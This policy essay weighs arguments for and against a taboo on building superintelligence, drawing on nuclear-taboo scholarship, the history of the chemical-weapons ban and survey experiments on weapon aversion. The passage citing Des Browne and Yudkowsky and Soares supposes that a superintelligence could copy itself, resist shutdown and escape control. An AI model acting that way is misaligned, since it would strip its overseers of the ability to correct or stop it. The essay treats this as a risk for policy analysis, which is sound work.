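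For many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best course was to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that this late pause is for learning from real systems and should not last for years or decades. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, for example by becoming permanent, so that superintelligence is never built.

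Bostrom's result depends heavily on counting only people alive now, and the paper leaves future generations for later work. For people alive now, a taboo that lasted sixty years would be nearly as bad as a permanent one, since most of them would die before it ended. For someone who also counts the billions who might live later, a sixty-year delay would be well worth a modest reduction in the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström treats the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

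### Leaving it to outlaws

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the Statement on Superintelligence, adapts an old slogan of American gun owners, warning that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". It argues that if the West imposed a ban, China would speed up, North Korea or Iran might pursue superintelligence covertly, and criminals and terrorists might build their own versions from leaked code or in underground laboratories.

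The slogan suits guns better than superintelligence. A criminal can buy a gun cheaply and keep it in a drawer, but training a leading AI model takes many scarce chips and the electricity to run them. Stigma would make both harder for a criminal gang to get. A gang might still steal a finished model, but only if someone else had built it. The argument is much more plausible for states, which can build data centres and bar outsiders from them.

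### Four predicted harms

Between them, these critics predict that a stigma would lead to secrecy and adverse selection, discourage safety research and spread too widely. Each harm depends on several things going wrong one after another.

Secrecy would do harm if a government wanted superintelligence badly enough to continue after open work became shameful, and if it could hide the chips, the power supply and the staff. The hidden project would also have to be more dangerous than the open one it replaced, perhaps because outside scientists could not point out its mistakes.

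Stigma could cause adverse selection, in which careful developers leave a field and reckless ones remain. One reason to expect this is that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate. The danger would grow only if the remaining developers took up much of the abandoned work and their carelessness outweighed the benefit of slower progress.

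Stigma would reduce safety research if people failed to distinguish those who study dangerous systems from those who build them, and researchers avoided the subject or lost their funding as a result. This would do harm only if nobody could do the lost work equally well on weaker systems that the taboo allowed.

In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, argues that no clear test separates research on superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so an effective ban would have to stop both. A stigma would be too broad in the same way if investors, legislators and the public could not tell the two apart and turned against both. It would do harm overall only if the damage to useful work, such as Kaplan's example of self-driving cars, outweighed the danger averted.

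An argument with many steps is easy to overrate because each step sounds reasonable. If an argument had three steps, each with an independent 70% chance of being true, all three would be true only about a third of the time. But a one-in-three chance of making the most dangerous technology more dangerous would still be a serious objection to the stigma.

### Futility and perversity

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that opponents of reform have used the same few arguments for two centuries, against the French Revolution, votes for all and the welfare state. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture that previewed his 1991 book *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, names three of them. The futility thesis holds that a reform will change nothing that matters. The perversity thesis holds that it will produce the opposite of what reformers want. The jeopardy thesis holds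 that it will do too much harm, typically by endangering something valuable that society has already won.

Realists object that a taboo would not hold, which is a futility argument. Secrecy, adverse selection and chilled safety research are perverse effects, because each would make an uncontrolled superintelligence more likely or more dangerous. Overbroad stigma belongs under jeopardy, the category for threats to existing benefits. Bostrom's worry about a permanent ban fits there loosely, though the benefits he fears losing lie in the future.

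Hirschman thought it difficult to argue futility and perversity together, and found that different critics generally made the two arguments. A reader's essay, *Thoughts on Albert O. Hirschman's The Rhetoric of Reaction (1991)* (2013), retells his example of the American welfare state. Some critics said welfare payments gave the poor a reason not to work, while others said the middle class captured the money before it reached the poor. If the poor never received the money, it could not have discouraged them from working.

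The objections to a taboo on superintelligence conflict in the same way. A taboo too weak to change behaviour cannot push anyone into working secretly, because people hide only what they expect others to punish. If the American government thinks that winning the race matters more than anyone's disapproval, it will build superintelligence openly and boast about it. If laboratories instead hid such work out of shame, that would be evidence that the stigma had force. The Mindplex article comes close to making both objections, since it calls the Statement futile and also says it could empower the people its signatories fear.

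Futility alone is also a weak reason to oppose a campaign. The essay's author once collected signatures for Amnesty International and met people who refused to sign because a petition would make no difference. If they were right, refusing would make no difference either, so they had no particular reason to refuse. Similarly, a taboo that restrained nobody would waste campaigners' time but leave the danger unchanged.

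Placing an argument in one of Hirschman's three categories does not refute it. A hostile notice in the Mises Review complained that almost any criticism of a proposal will fit one of them if the critic accepts the proposal's aims. Sunstein (2022), in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, finds that evidence sometimes supports such claims but that they are often speculation. In his example from American pensions, two legal scholars argued that automatic enrolment had reduced total saving. More workers joined, but many stayed at a default contribution of 3% of pay, less than they might have chosen. This is a good model for a perversity argument because it identifies the people whose behaviour changed and a measurable amount. In a passage quoted by Meldolesi (2020), in *¡Finalmente, un manifiesto!*, Hirschman later advised reformers to look out for the real dangers that their opponents are quick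 to see.

### A taboo that binds only some

A taboo on superintelligence could both fail and do harm if it binds only some actors. If six of ten equally able laboratories stop out of shame and one of the other four eventually builds superintelligence, the taboo has failed in its purpose. It has also removed six competitors, and if those were the careful ones, the resulting system is more dangerous than it might have been.

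Belrose argued that a worldwide pause was improbable and explicitly based her predictions on one that some countries joined and others ignored. The same split could occur between companies, if one depends on public goodwill and another does not, or within a government that condemns superintelligence in public while its intelligence service builds it.

Strict realists cannot easily adopt this position. If every great power puts security first, the United States should break the taboo as readily as China, and neither would be at a disadvantage. The combined objection holds only if some states are more susceptible to shame than others. NIPP, the American defence think tank, makes a similar assumption when it complains about Washington's loyalty to treaties.

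On this view a taboo is most dangerous when it restrains only some developers, because it leaves reckless ones to take over. A taboo that restrained nobody would do little damage. A universal one would remove the danger of a reckless takeover, although it might bring about the permanent ban that Bostrom fears. A campaign that begins in Britain and the United States has to pass through a stage of partial restraint even if its goal is a worldwide taboo, so Belrose's question about the stop-gap is hard to dismiss. But she also assumed that AI would advance somewhat more slowly in the countries outside the pause. Campaigners could count that delay as a gain, especially if they used it to bring more countries in.

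## The defenders' case: taboos change what states want

Realists and most of the critics who fear side effects treat a taboo as an obstacle to something a government already wants. Constructivists reply that a taboo can also change what the government wants. Their best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945.

The American political scientist Nina Tannenwald set out this evidence in an article, *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999), and expanded it in a 2007 book of the same name. She studied American decisions in the war against Japan, the Korean War, the Vietnam War and the Gulf War of 1991. The enemy in each war could not have struck back with nuclear weapons of its own. If officials were weighing only practical consequences, their records should be full of discussion about targets, stockpiles and the risk of a wider war. If a taboo influenced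 them, some should also have said that using the bomb was wrong, or complained that other people thought so.

### Restraint, identity and permission

She found plenty of complaints. In 1953 President Eisenhower wanted to treat atomic weapons as ordinary ones and use them to end the stalemate in Korea. He told his National Security Council that the "tabu" surrounding them would have to be destroyed. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb in the present state of world opinion. Both men were speaking in private, so they had little reason to invent a constraint they disliked. Neither thought the weapon immoral, but other people's taboo restrained them. It is uncertain how firmly it did so, because in May the council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if peace talks failed, and a few weeks later the Chinese agreed to acceptable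 terms.

Tannenwald argues that a taboo also shapes how a government sees itself. In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic bomb as a legitimate weapon, and 80% of Americans surveyed after the war approved of its use. By 1991 officials treated nuclear restraint as part of being a civilised country. When someone asked White House chief of staff John Sununu about using small nuclear weapons against Iraq, he reportedly answered that "we just don't do things like that". President George H. W. Bush had already decided not to retaliate with them even if Iraq used chemical weapons.

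A realist would say that the United States did not need nuclear weapons in 1991 because its conventional ones were good enough. Tannenwald agrees, but she thinks the stigma against nuclear weapons had encouraged American leaders to pay for conventional weapons that could do the same jobs. Something similar had happened in Korea, where the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, saw few useful targets for atomic weapons. In 1951 a research group from Johns Hopkins University found many large targets, but also found that almost no troops had trained to use atomic weapons on a battlefield. Tannenwald traces this lack of training partly to President Truman's reluctance to plan for such a war.

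The constructivists' best answer to the claim that states give up only useless weapons is that a taboo can itself make a weapon less useful, by diverting money, training and talent elsewhere. A later cost-benefit calculation will then count against the weapon. This answer is hard to test. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, a purely self-interested United States would also have wanted better conventional forces, and Tannenwald accepts that both explanations predict this change.

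Her third effect, less welcome to campaigners, is that a taboo marking one weapon as monstrous can make others look acceptable. In 1991 American-led forces used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear blasts, and destroyed Iraqi power and water systems. Very many civilians died from disease and from lack of food, clean water and medical care. A taboo on superintelligence could likewise make a lethal military AI look acceptable because a general still commanded it.

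### Khe Sanh, 1968

In early 1968 North Vietnamese forces besieged American marines at Khe Sanh, a remote base in South Vietnam. At the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the American commander, General William Westmoreland, set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Westmoreland thought this prudent, and later wrote that a few small nuclear weapons, or even the threat of them, might have ended the war quickly. Officials in Washington soon closed the group for fear of a leak. Rumours spread anyway and caused a public outcry, and the White House and the Pentagon denied that anyone was considering such weapons. President Johnson did not want to face the decision, and kept asking his commanders to assure him that conventional forces could hold the base. In March a group of elder statesmen advising on the war concluded that using atomic weapons was "unthinkable", apparently without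 discussion.

Deterrence explains part of this. Officials worried that a nuclear strike could bring China into the war, and a few feared the Soviet Union might follow. But McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, recalled that fear of a nuclear reply had played very little part. He also thought that small nuclear weapons could have destroyed bridges, ports and airfields, quite possibly with fewer deaths than the war caused. Fear of retaliation is an even weaker explanation for why merely studying the option caused a scandal.

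In an earlier episode, the taboo did not depend on the damage a weapon would do. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the armed forces, described some hypothetical devices to planners at the State Department. In one, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would have only conventional effects on the target. In another, the explosion would take place inside the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in anger, wherever it happened and whatever it did. They may have been thinking more about the political consequences than about right and wrong, but they were clearly objecting to the technology itself.

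Khe Sanh is an incomplete test because conventional forces held the base, so Johnson never had to choose between a nuclear strike and losing the garrison. In their 1996 chapter *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald respond to the wider point that the United States never faced a nuclear decision with its vital interests at stake. They find it more telling that American leaders once considered nuclear strikes for much smaller stakes, whereas most people now assume that only the direst emergency could justify one. That is good evidence that the threshold for nuclear use rose, but it doesn't show what a government would do in such an emergency, and a government might see a race to superintelligence as one.

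Tannenwald argues that the pattern of restraint since 1945 makes no sense without the taboo, but she does not claim that the taboo explains most of it. She also admits that an open democracy may be an easy case for the taboo, and suggests that countries such as Israel and Pakistan might respect it only because others hold it. Researchers have since tested the taboo with survey experiments, and the results are disputed.

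### How gas became special

Gas is an odd weapon to ban if governments ban the weapons that are objectively worst. Explosives and bullets killed far more people in the First World War, and soldiers can protect themselves against gas with masks. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas one of the most humane weapons of warfare. The political scientist Richard Price has traced how gas nevertheless came to be singled out, and much of that history was accidental.

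In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, explains that they agreed easily because nobody had yet developed such shells and they did not seem very important. Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, arguing that it was no crueller than blowing men apart, and other armies followed. The ban did not stop them, but it had made gas controversial in a way that high explosive was not.

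After the war the American and British chemical industries wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to survive. Price and Tannenwald describe how lobbyists for these groups exaggerated what future gas attacks could do, and how the fear this created helped people who wanted gas banned. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its first use. Delegates accepted the ban partly because it seemed only to repeat older promises. The treaty never came into force, but diplomats copied its clause into the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which became the foundation of the modern taboo.

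Campaigners against superintelligence can take some encouragement from this. Governments found it easiest to ban gas shells before anyone had them, and a weak rule that armies had already broken still served as a precedent for stronger ones. AI executives who warn that their product might end humanity also resemble the gas lobby. But the delegates of 1899 thought they were giving up very little. Today's governments have heard for years that advanced AI will decide which country leads the world, so none of them will see a ban as a small concession.

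### Two objections to a bomb

A person can oppose nuclear weapons because they are nuclear or because they slaughter civilians, and the difference matters once the weapons change. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2024), a paper in the journal International Organization, argues that debates about nuclear restraint blur several distinctions of this kind. Rationalists, for example, often treat deterrence as a single mechanism, but a government may hold back because retaliation would be unbearable or because it is convinced that the enemy would retaliate.

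The paper tests these mechanisms against new low-yield, precisely guided nuclear weapons. It cites an estimate that an American attack on Chinese missile silos would kill three to four million people with today's standard warheads, but might kill as few as 700 with precise ones. If the damage of nuclear war is what restrains governments, such weapons make war more likely. If the credibility of threats matters more, they make it less likely, because an enemy will believe a threat that is not suicidal to carry out. A taboo on all nuclear weapons should be unaffected, but a rule against killing civilians would restrain governments much less.

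According to the paper, scholars who study norms as fixed constraints also tend to overlook how people argue about them. People choose among competing norms and use their opponents' words to argue against them. When American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that this was a reason to build more accurate weapons.

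Campaigners against superintelligence are open to the same reply. The Statement on Superintelligence objects to a system that nobody can control, so a company could answer that it is building one that people can control. Each plausible safety method that a developer produces weakens an objection based on danger, but it would not weaken a taboo on superintelligence itself. Such a taboo could become permanent, though, which is the risk that worries Bostrom.

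### Shame without a treaty

Tannenwald's taboo mainly influences presidents and generals, but the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that stigma could slow AI by influencing everyone else. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke moral disgust, which would spread to anyone connected with the industry. Researchers would move to other well-paid fields, investors would sell, and suppliers of chips, office space and legal advice would stay away. Laws would come later and be easier to enforce, because people who thought the work was evil would report it. Miller thought AI researchers would be especially vulnerable to stigma because they were used to admiration.

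Some of this is plausible. A laboratory depends on a small number of skilled people who could easily work elsewhere, and a few employees of leading companies already support the Sanders and Casar bill. But Miller's more extreme predictions, such as landlords refusing to rent to AI researchers, have not come true, and investors are still putting enormous sums into AI. A government laboratory could also do without private investors. Miller's comparison with intelligence research and behaviour genetics also supports his opponents. He says decades of hostility left those fields with unusually stubborn and disagreeable researchers, which is close to the adverse selection that critics fear.

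Miller also cites human cloning, where stigma came before bans. A guest in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) used the same example to dispute the idea that people will inevitably build anything profitable. Cloning refutes that idea in its simplest form, but it is weak evidence about rivalry between states, because a clone takes about twenty years to grow up and no government expected a military advantage from one.

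### A prize nobody could keep

The leading advocates of a ban on superintelligence appeal more to states' self-interest than to shame. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, the group behind the British bill. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that no country gains from a technology that could overpower every government's security forces, including its own. He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and work with other countries to stop it everywhere, using export controls, sanctions and intelligence. He adds that stopping it may be possible for only a few years, because better algorithms and chips could eventually let small groups build such a system unnoticed.

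In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former British defence secretary Des Browne argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons understates the point. He writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. A state that built one would be handing control to the system.

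The defenders' strongest argument against realism is that a state gains no decisive strategic advantage from a superintelligence it cannot control. It is their strongest because it accepts the realists' premises, including that such an advantage may tempt a state to break a taboo. If the argument is right, a government that cared only about its own survival would refuse to build a system it could not control, and so would one that thought building it shameful.

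Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, use this argument to answer people who expect some country to cheat. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, they call AI development "a race to suicide". They think people who expect cheating imagine a leader who sees a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They admit that some leader might take that bet, but they think the real odds of disaster are far worse.

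Whether a leader would build superintelligence depends heavily on the risk that it kills everyone. Suppose the leader counts victory as a gain of 1, everyone's death as a loss of L, and not building as zero. At a 5% risk, the leader builds if 0.95 is greater than 0.05 × L, which means L is below 19. At a 50% risk, the leader builds only if L is below 1, meaning that winning matters more than everyone's survival. Almost any leader would refuse at 50%, but quite a few might accept at 5%, especially if they expected a rival to build the system anyway.

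The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that their own scientists, like their rivals', would lose control of a superintelligence. President Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins suggests that he does not believe this. Hearing the warning does not seem to be enough either, because people can take a danger seriously and still think that they will be the ones to overcome it. Miotti points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has repeatedly called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

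In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the obstacle is people's failure to understand the threat. But understanding it would remove only the reason to build superintelligence. A government could still want the most powerful system it could control, and nobody knows exactly where that limit is. Several governments could therefore agree that superintelligence would be suicidal and still race towards the limit.

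Yudkowsky and Soares would back up understanding with monitoring, and with military force against a country that presses ahead. According to MIRI (2026), their institute has published proposals for an international agreement. They note that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them. This supports their claim that rulers avoid suicide, but it is an awkward precedent for a ban on building, because North Korea did build the weapons.

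Mearsheimer would say that the taboo then adds little to self-interest. It could still matter when leaders are unsure of the odds, because a government that keeps recalculating them could make a disastrous mistake on any one occasion. A taboo would make it harder for the government to reopen the question.

### Where the three positions part

Much of the dispute between realists, critics who fear harm and defenders of a taboo comes down to questions of fact:

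- Do people refuse a forbidden weapon when it would clearly work better than the alternatives? Realists expect most to accept it, while defenders expect many to refuse.
- Have prohibitions survived when breaking them promised a real military advantage, or when a government was badly frightened?
- How likely must loss of control be before a self-interested state stops racing, and could leaders come to believe that the risk is that high?
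- Can a state hide the work? Critics expect stigma to drive it into secret programmes. Miotti thinks that the chip supply chain and the size of data centres would give it away.
- When careful developers stop, how much of their work do others take up, and are those others more reckless? Miller expects a shortage of talent and money to slow the whole field.
- Can investors, officials and the public tell people who build superintelligence from safety researchers and from companies making harmless products?
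- When governments break a norm, do they deny it or defend what they did? Constructivists take denial as a sign that the norm still has force, but a realist may see only a cheap lie.

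## Whether people uphold weapon taboos when the weapon looks useful

If taboos work as constructivists think, many people should refuse a forbidden weapon even when it would work better than anything else. Political scientists have tested this on the public in survey experiments for more than a decade. They write a story about a military crisis, give slightly different versions to different groups, and ask what the government should do. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a difference in the groups' answers should come from the difference in the story.

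### A laboratory in Syria

Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013), in *Atomic Aversion*, told Americans that al-Qaeda was building an atomic bomb in a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could attack it with either nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike had a 90% chance of success, and the conventional strike had a 90%, 70% or 45% chance, depending on the version of the scenario. The two strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. About one person in five preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half preferred it when the conventional strike was half as likely to succeed.

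Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and chooses mainly by military usefulness. Those who opposed nuclear use also seemed to follow a logic of consequences, but over a longer period, since they worried mostly about setting a precedent that other states might later follow by using nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

The result is close to what realists would predict, but about half of the respondents still rejected the nuclear strike when the alternative would probably fail and leave terrorists with a bomb. Aversion that widespread, even in such a case, constrains a democratic government. It is not a taboo in the strict sense, though, because a large share of people were willing to consider a nuclear strike and some chose it even when it offered no advantage.

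### Twenty thousand soldiers

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) reports a July 2015 YouGov survey that gave a representative sample of Americans a modern version of President Truman's choice in 1945. In the scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war in Iran, and taking Tehran would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead attack the city of Mashhad, deliberately killing civilians to shock the Iranian government into surrendering.

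The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports the share of people who preferred each of three versions of the attack to the invasion. The share was 67% for a conventional strike killing 100,000 civilians, 55.6% for a nuclear strike killing the same number, and 47.7% for a nuclear strike killing two million. About 59% said they would approve of a nuclear strike if the president ordered one. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that the public's commitment to sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

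The first two versions give the most useful comparison for judging a nuclear taboo, because only the weapon differs between them. Support was about 11 percentage points lower when the strike was nuclear. It fell another 8 points when the death toll was twenty times higher, an increase of 1.9 million. So people were averse to nuclear weapons as such, and this aversion reduced support slightly more than the additional deaths did, but neither was close to decisive for most people.

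Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, thought the study's design had made Americans look more bloodthirsty than they are, because respondents had to choose between two terrible options and nobody reminded them that one was a war crime. They repeated a key question from the study with variations, focused more on the bombing of civilians than on the choice of weapon, and let people answer in their own way. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump*, about 80% of their respondents agreed that targeting civilians is always wrong, and 80% knew that international law forbids it. Of those who did not know this, 72% preferred to strike the city, compared with 45% of those who did.

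People who know the laws of war may differ from other people in many ways, so this gap doesn't prove that knowledge changed anyone's mind. The study has better evidence, because the researchers also varied the order of the questions. UMass Amherst reports that people who had to think about law and ethics before answering were much less likely to agree to the strike. People can therefore hold a norm without applying it until someone mentions it, which is a good reason to have lawyers present when leaders choose targets. But 45% of the people who knew the strike was illegal wanted it.

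Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen also worried, in *Breaking Bad?*, that such experiments may themselves weaken respondents' sensitivity to the laws of war, or even change what they think the laws are. A story in which generals calmly offer the president a massacre may suggest that massacres are an ordinary option. Sagan and Valentino's side replied, in the exchange published as *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, that a norm's strength can be measured only by setting it against something else people value. Both are right. The Iran story shows what people will accept when officials already treat the forbidden act as an option, which is also when a taboo would have to prevent it.

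The two camps can read the same survey result in opposite ways. After a later survey about a strike on North Korea, Carpenter pointed out on the blog Duck of Minerva that 77% of Americans had opposed killing civilians. Others had presented the result as a shocking willingness to kill them.

### The price of restraint

If the aversion to nuclear weapons were a taboo, it should not matter much how many soldiers a strike would save. Slovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. In the autumn of 2024, they asked 2,957 Americans about a similar imagined war in Iran, which the United States would win with or without a nuclear strike. They varied the number of American soldiers who would die without one. When the story gave no number, 13.8% preferred a strike killing 100,000 Iranian civilians. That share rose to more than a fifth when 100 soldiers would die and to half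 when 40,000 would. Support for a strike killing two million civilians rose less, from 14.8% to 35.9%.

The researchers then offered the smaller strike as a second option to people who had at first seen only the larger one, and total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6% to 40%. The supporters now included 169 people who had refused to use a nuclear weapon a few minutes earlier. One wrote that 100,000 deaths seemed "kind of like a bargain". When people who had seen only the smaller strike were also offered the larger one, total support barely changed, going from 31.6% to 32.2%. A few were so appalled by the comparison that they stopped supporting bombing altogether.

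Slovic and colleagues take the rise in support as evidence against a taboo, and on the strict definition it is. The aversion depends on how many soldiers are at risk. Most people reject the nuclear strike when the number is small, but about half prefer it when the number is large enough. That threshold may have risen since 2015. Sagan and Valentino found that 55.6% of Americans preferred the strike when the alternative was 20,000 deaths, while Slovic and colleagues had to raise the figure to 40,000 before half did. In 2021 Joshua Schwartz repeated the Iran scenario and found that 40.1% preferred the strike to continuing the ground war. He suggested that the norm might have strengthened somewhat, but the three studies recruited respondents through different survey companies, and that alone could produce a gap of this size.

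### Who presses the button

In the original laboratory and Iran stories, the attacker was the United States. *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (Schwartz 2024) kept the stories but varied the attacker. In one version of the laboratory story, a strike on an Islamic State bomb factory has already killed 1,000 civilians. Among Americans, 53.8% approved if the United States had carried out the strike and 54.3% if France had. Approval was 14 points lower for a Russian strike than for an American one, and 10 points lower for a Pakistani one. Indians likewise judged an American strike no more harshly than an Indian one, and both less harshly than a Pakistani one.

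American officials have long feared that using a nuclear weapon would lose them their allies, and defenders of the nuclear taboo count that fear as one of the ways the taboo works. Schwartz's results suggest that the fear may be exaggerated, at least when the victims are terrorists or citizens of a hostile state without nuclear weapons, although Americans' views of a French strike are an imperfect guide to French views of an American one. Even a mistaken fear can sustain the taboo, since a leader who expects disgrace will hold back, but the taboo would then be vulnerable to leaders learning that the fear was mistaken.

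Schwartz also found that more people would approve of a nuclear strike once somebody else had decided on it than would choose it themselves. In his Iran scenario, 53.7% said they would approve of an American nuclear strike on the city, but only 40.1% preferred it to the ground war. About a third preferred the strike to pulling the troops out, an option that Sagan and Valentino had not offered. A president would meet more resistance by asking the public before a strike than by explaining it afterward.

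If people judged superintelligence in the same way, a taboo on it would be uneven. The public might be horrified by a Chinese project but forgive an American one, or object to a proposal but accept the finished system. This would fit the realist view that governments use norms against their rivals and ignore them at home.

### Separating the weapon from the damage

Most of these experiments pair the weapon with a particular death toll and a particular chance of success. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) separated these factors in *Too brutal for war*. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Respondents read that Japan was in conflict with both China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and that the American military was considering a strike on a factory making weapons for enemy warships.

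The researchers used a conjoint design, in which a computer assembles each option from randomly chosen features. Every strike had four:

- the target, a Chinese or a Russian factory;
- the weapon, which was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear;
- the chance of destroying the factory, either 65% or 95%;
- the number of people killed, described as "some", "many" or "a massive amount".

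Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and chose one from each pair. The features varied independently, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. A conventional strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success and "some" deaths scored 2.84, a little below neutral. Changing one feature at a time moved the score as follows.

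| Change to the strike | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

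The target made almost no difference. The small advantage of cyber weapons in these ratings could be due to chance, but the rest of the order is clear, with a wide gap between cluster munitions and the three weapons of mass destruction.

Allison and colleagues call casualties the main influence on support, and 71.4% of respondents said casualties had been very important to them, against 57.6% for the type of weapon. In their ratings, however, making a strike nuclear lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". The table's figures add up to a score of 2.11 for a nuclear strike that killed "some" people and had a 95% chance of success. A conventional strike that killed "a massive amount" of people and had a 65% chance would score 2.27, so respondents on average preferred the deadlier and less reliable attack as long as it was not nuclear.

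This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people object to weapons only because of what they do. The State Department planners reacted similarly in 1965, when they opposed any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects. A 30-point improvement in the chance of success raised approval by 0.18, which offset only about a fifth of the drop caused by the nuclear label. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike that would very probably work and a non-nuclear one with more moderate odds, 76% chose the non-nuclear one.

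The realist's best reply is that people infer consequences from a weapon's label. Someone who reads that a nuclear bomb will kill "some" people may not believe it, or may think of fallout and the precedent it would set. Some of the figures fit this explanation. Raising the stated deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered the rating of a conventional strike by 0.72 points but that of a nuclear strike by only 0.30, perhaps because people had already assumed the worst.

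Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation, since China and Russia both have nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues asked how likely China was to respond with a significant counterattack, and about 87% of respondents expected one after either a conventional or a chemical strike. People thought a biological attack was somewhat more likely to bring a response than a nuclear one, yet they disliked the nuclear attack more. They thought cluster munitions were the most likely to lead to escalation, yet were fairly tolerant of them. So the likelihood of retaliation cannot explain how people ranked the weapons. But the researchers did not ask how bad the retaliation would be, and a Chinese nuclear missile is much worse than a conventional one, so part of the aversion could still be fear.

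Different stakes help explain why this study's results differ from those of *Atomic Aversion*. A factory supplying warships in someone else's dispute, the target here, matters much less to an American than the terrorist group's atomic bomb in the older study. The conventional strike in *Atomic Aversion* could also have as little as half the nuclear strike's chance of success, whereas the gap here was never wider than 65% against 95%. Respondents here also had several other weapons to compare with a nuclear one, while earlier studies had usually offered one alternative or none. It seems likely that most people have a strong aversion to using nuclear weapons in any ordinary military situation, but that a sufficiently frightening one will override it for about half of them.

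Realists are therefore right about extreme cases, but wrong if they claim that usefulness explains the everyday pattern. Everyday restraint may also carry over into extreme cases because of the lack of training that Tannenwald described.

### Chemical weapons and polite lies

The evidence on chemical weapons is less consistent. Michal Smetana and colleagues found in 2023 that Americans were more averse to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, perhaps because they associate gas with "rogue" states. Allison and colleagues found the opposite in a survey that did not mention such states. If mentioning who uses a weapon can reverse the ranking, part of the stigma on gas attaches to its users. Campaigners could use this effect to stigmatise superintelligence, but only if the public came to see the people building it as disreputable.

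Christopher Blair, Jonathan Chu and Schwartz (2022) found that many self-described believers in the chemical taboo were insincere, and hid their real views even in an anonymous online survey. According to Schwartz, they found no such concealment about nuclear weapons. Fewer people hold the chemical taboo than claim to, but because people only lie about an opinion that would embarrass them, the concealment shows that the norm has social force even among those who privately reject it. By the same reasoning, Americans who want to use nuclear weapons apparently see little shame in saying so.

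People who don't believe in a norm can still keep it going for a long time by supporting it in public, because each of them helps persuade the others that everyone else believes in it. But they are unlikely to defend it once a respected leader publicly rejects it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Americans. In a 2023 study, Smetana and Michal Onderco found that Russians were significantly more likely to disapprove of a nuclear attack than of a conventional one in a war with NATO in the Baltic states. This suggests the aversion isn't unique to Western democracies. But Schwartz points out that this is an easy test of the taboo, because NATO could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Asking about a strike on Ukraine, which has none, would be a harder test.

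### From the public to the president

Survey respondents do not command nuclear weapons, and they have only a few minutes to decide and no responsibility for the result. Their answers matter to the argument only if leaders think the same way or care what the public thinks.

There is decent evidence that leaders care about public opinion when deciding whether to use force. In an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found them more willing to use military force when they learned that the public supported it, because they feared that defying voters would hurt them politically. Smetana and colleagues found in 2025 that public preferences can also affect policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons. Strong public opposition to a strike would restrain a president, but a public that wanted revenge for thousands of dead soldiers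 might push a reluctant president into ordering one.

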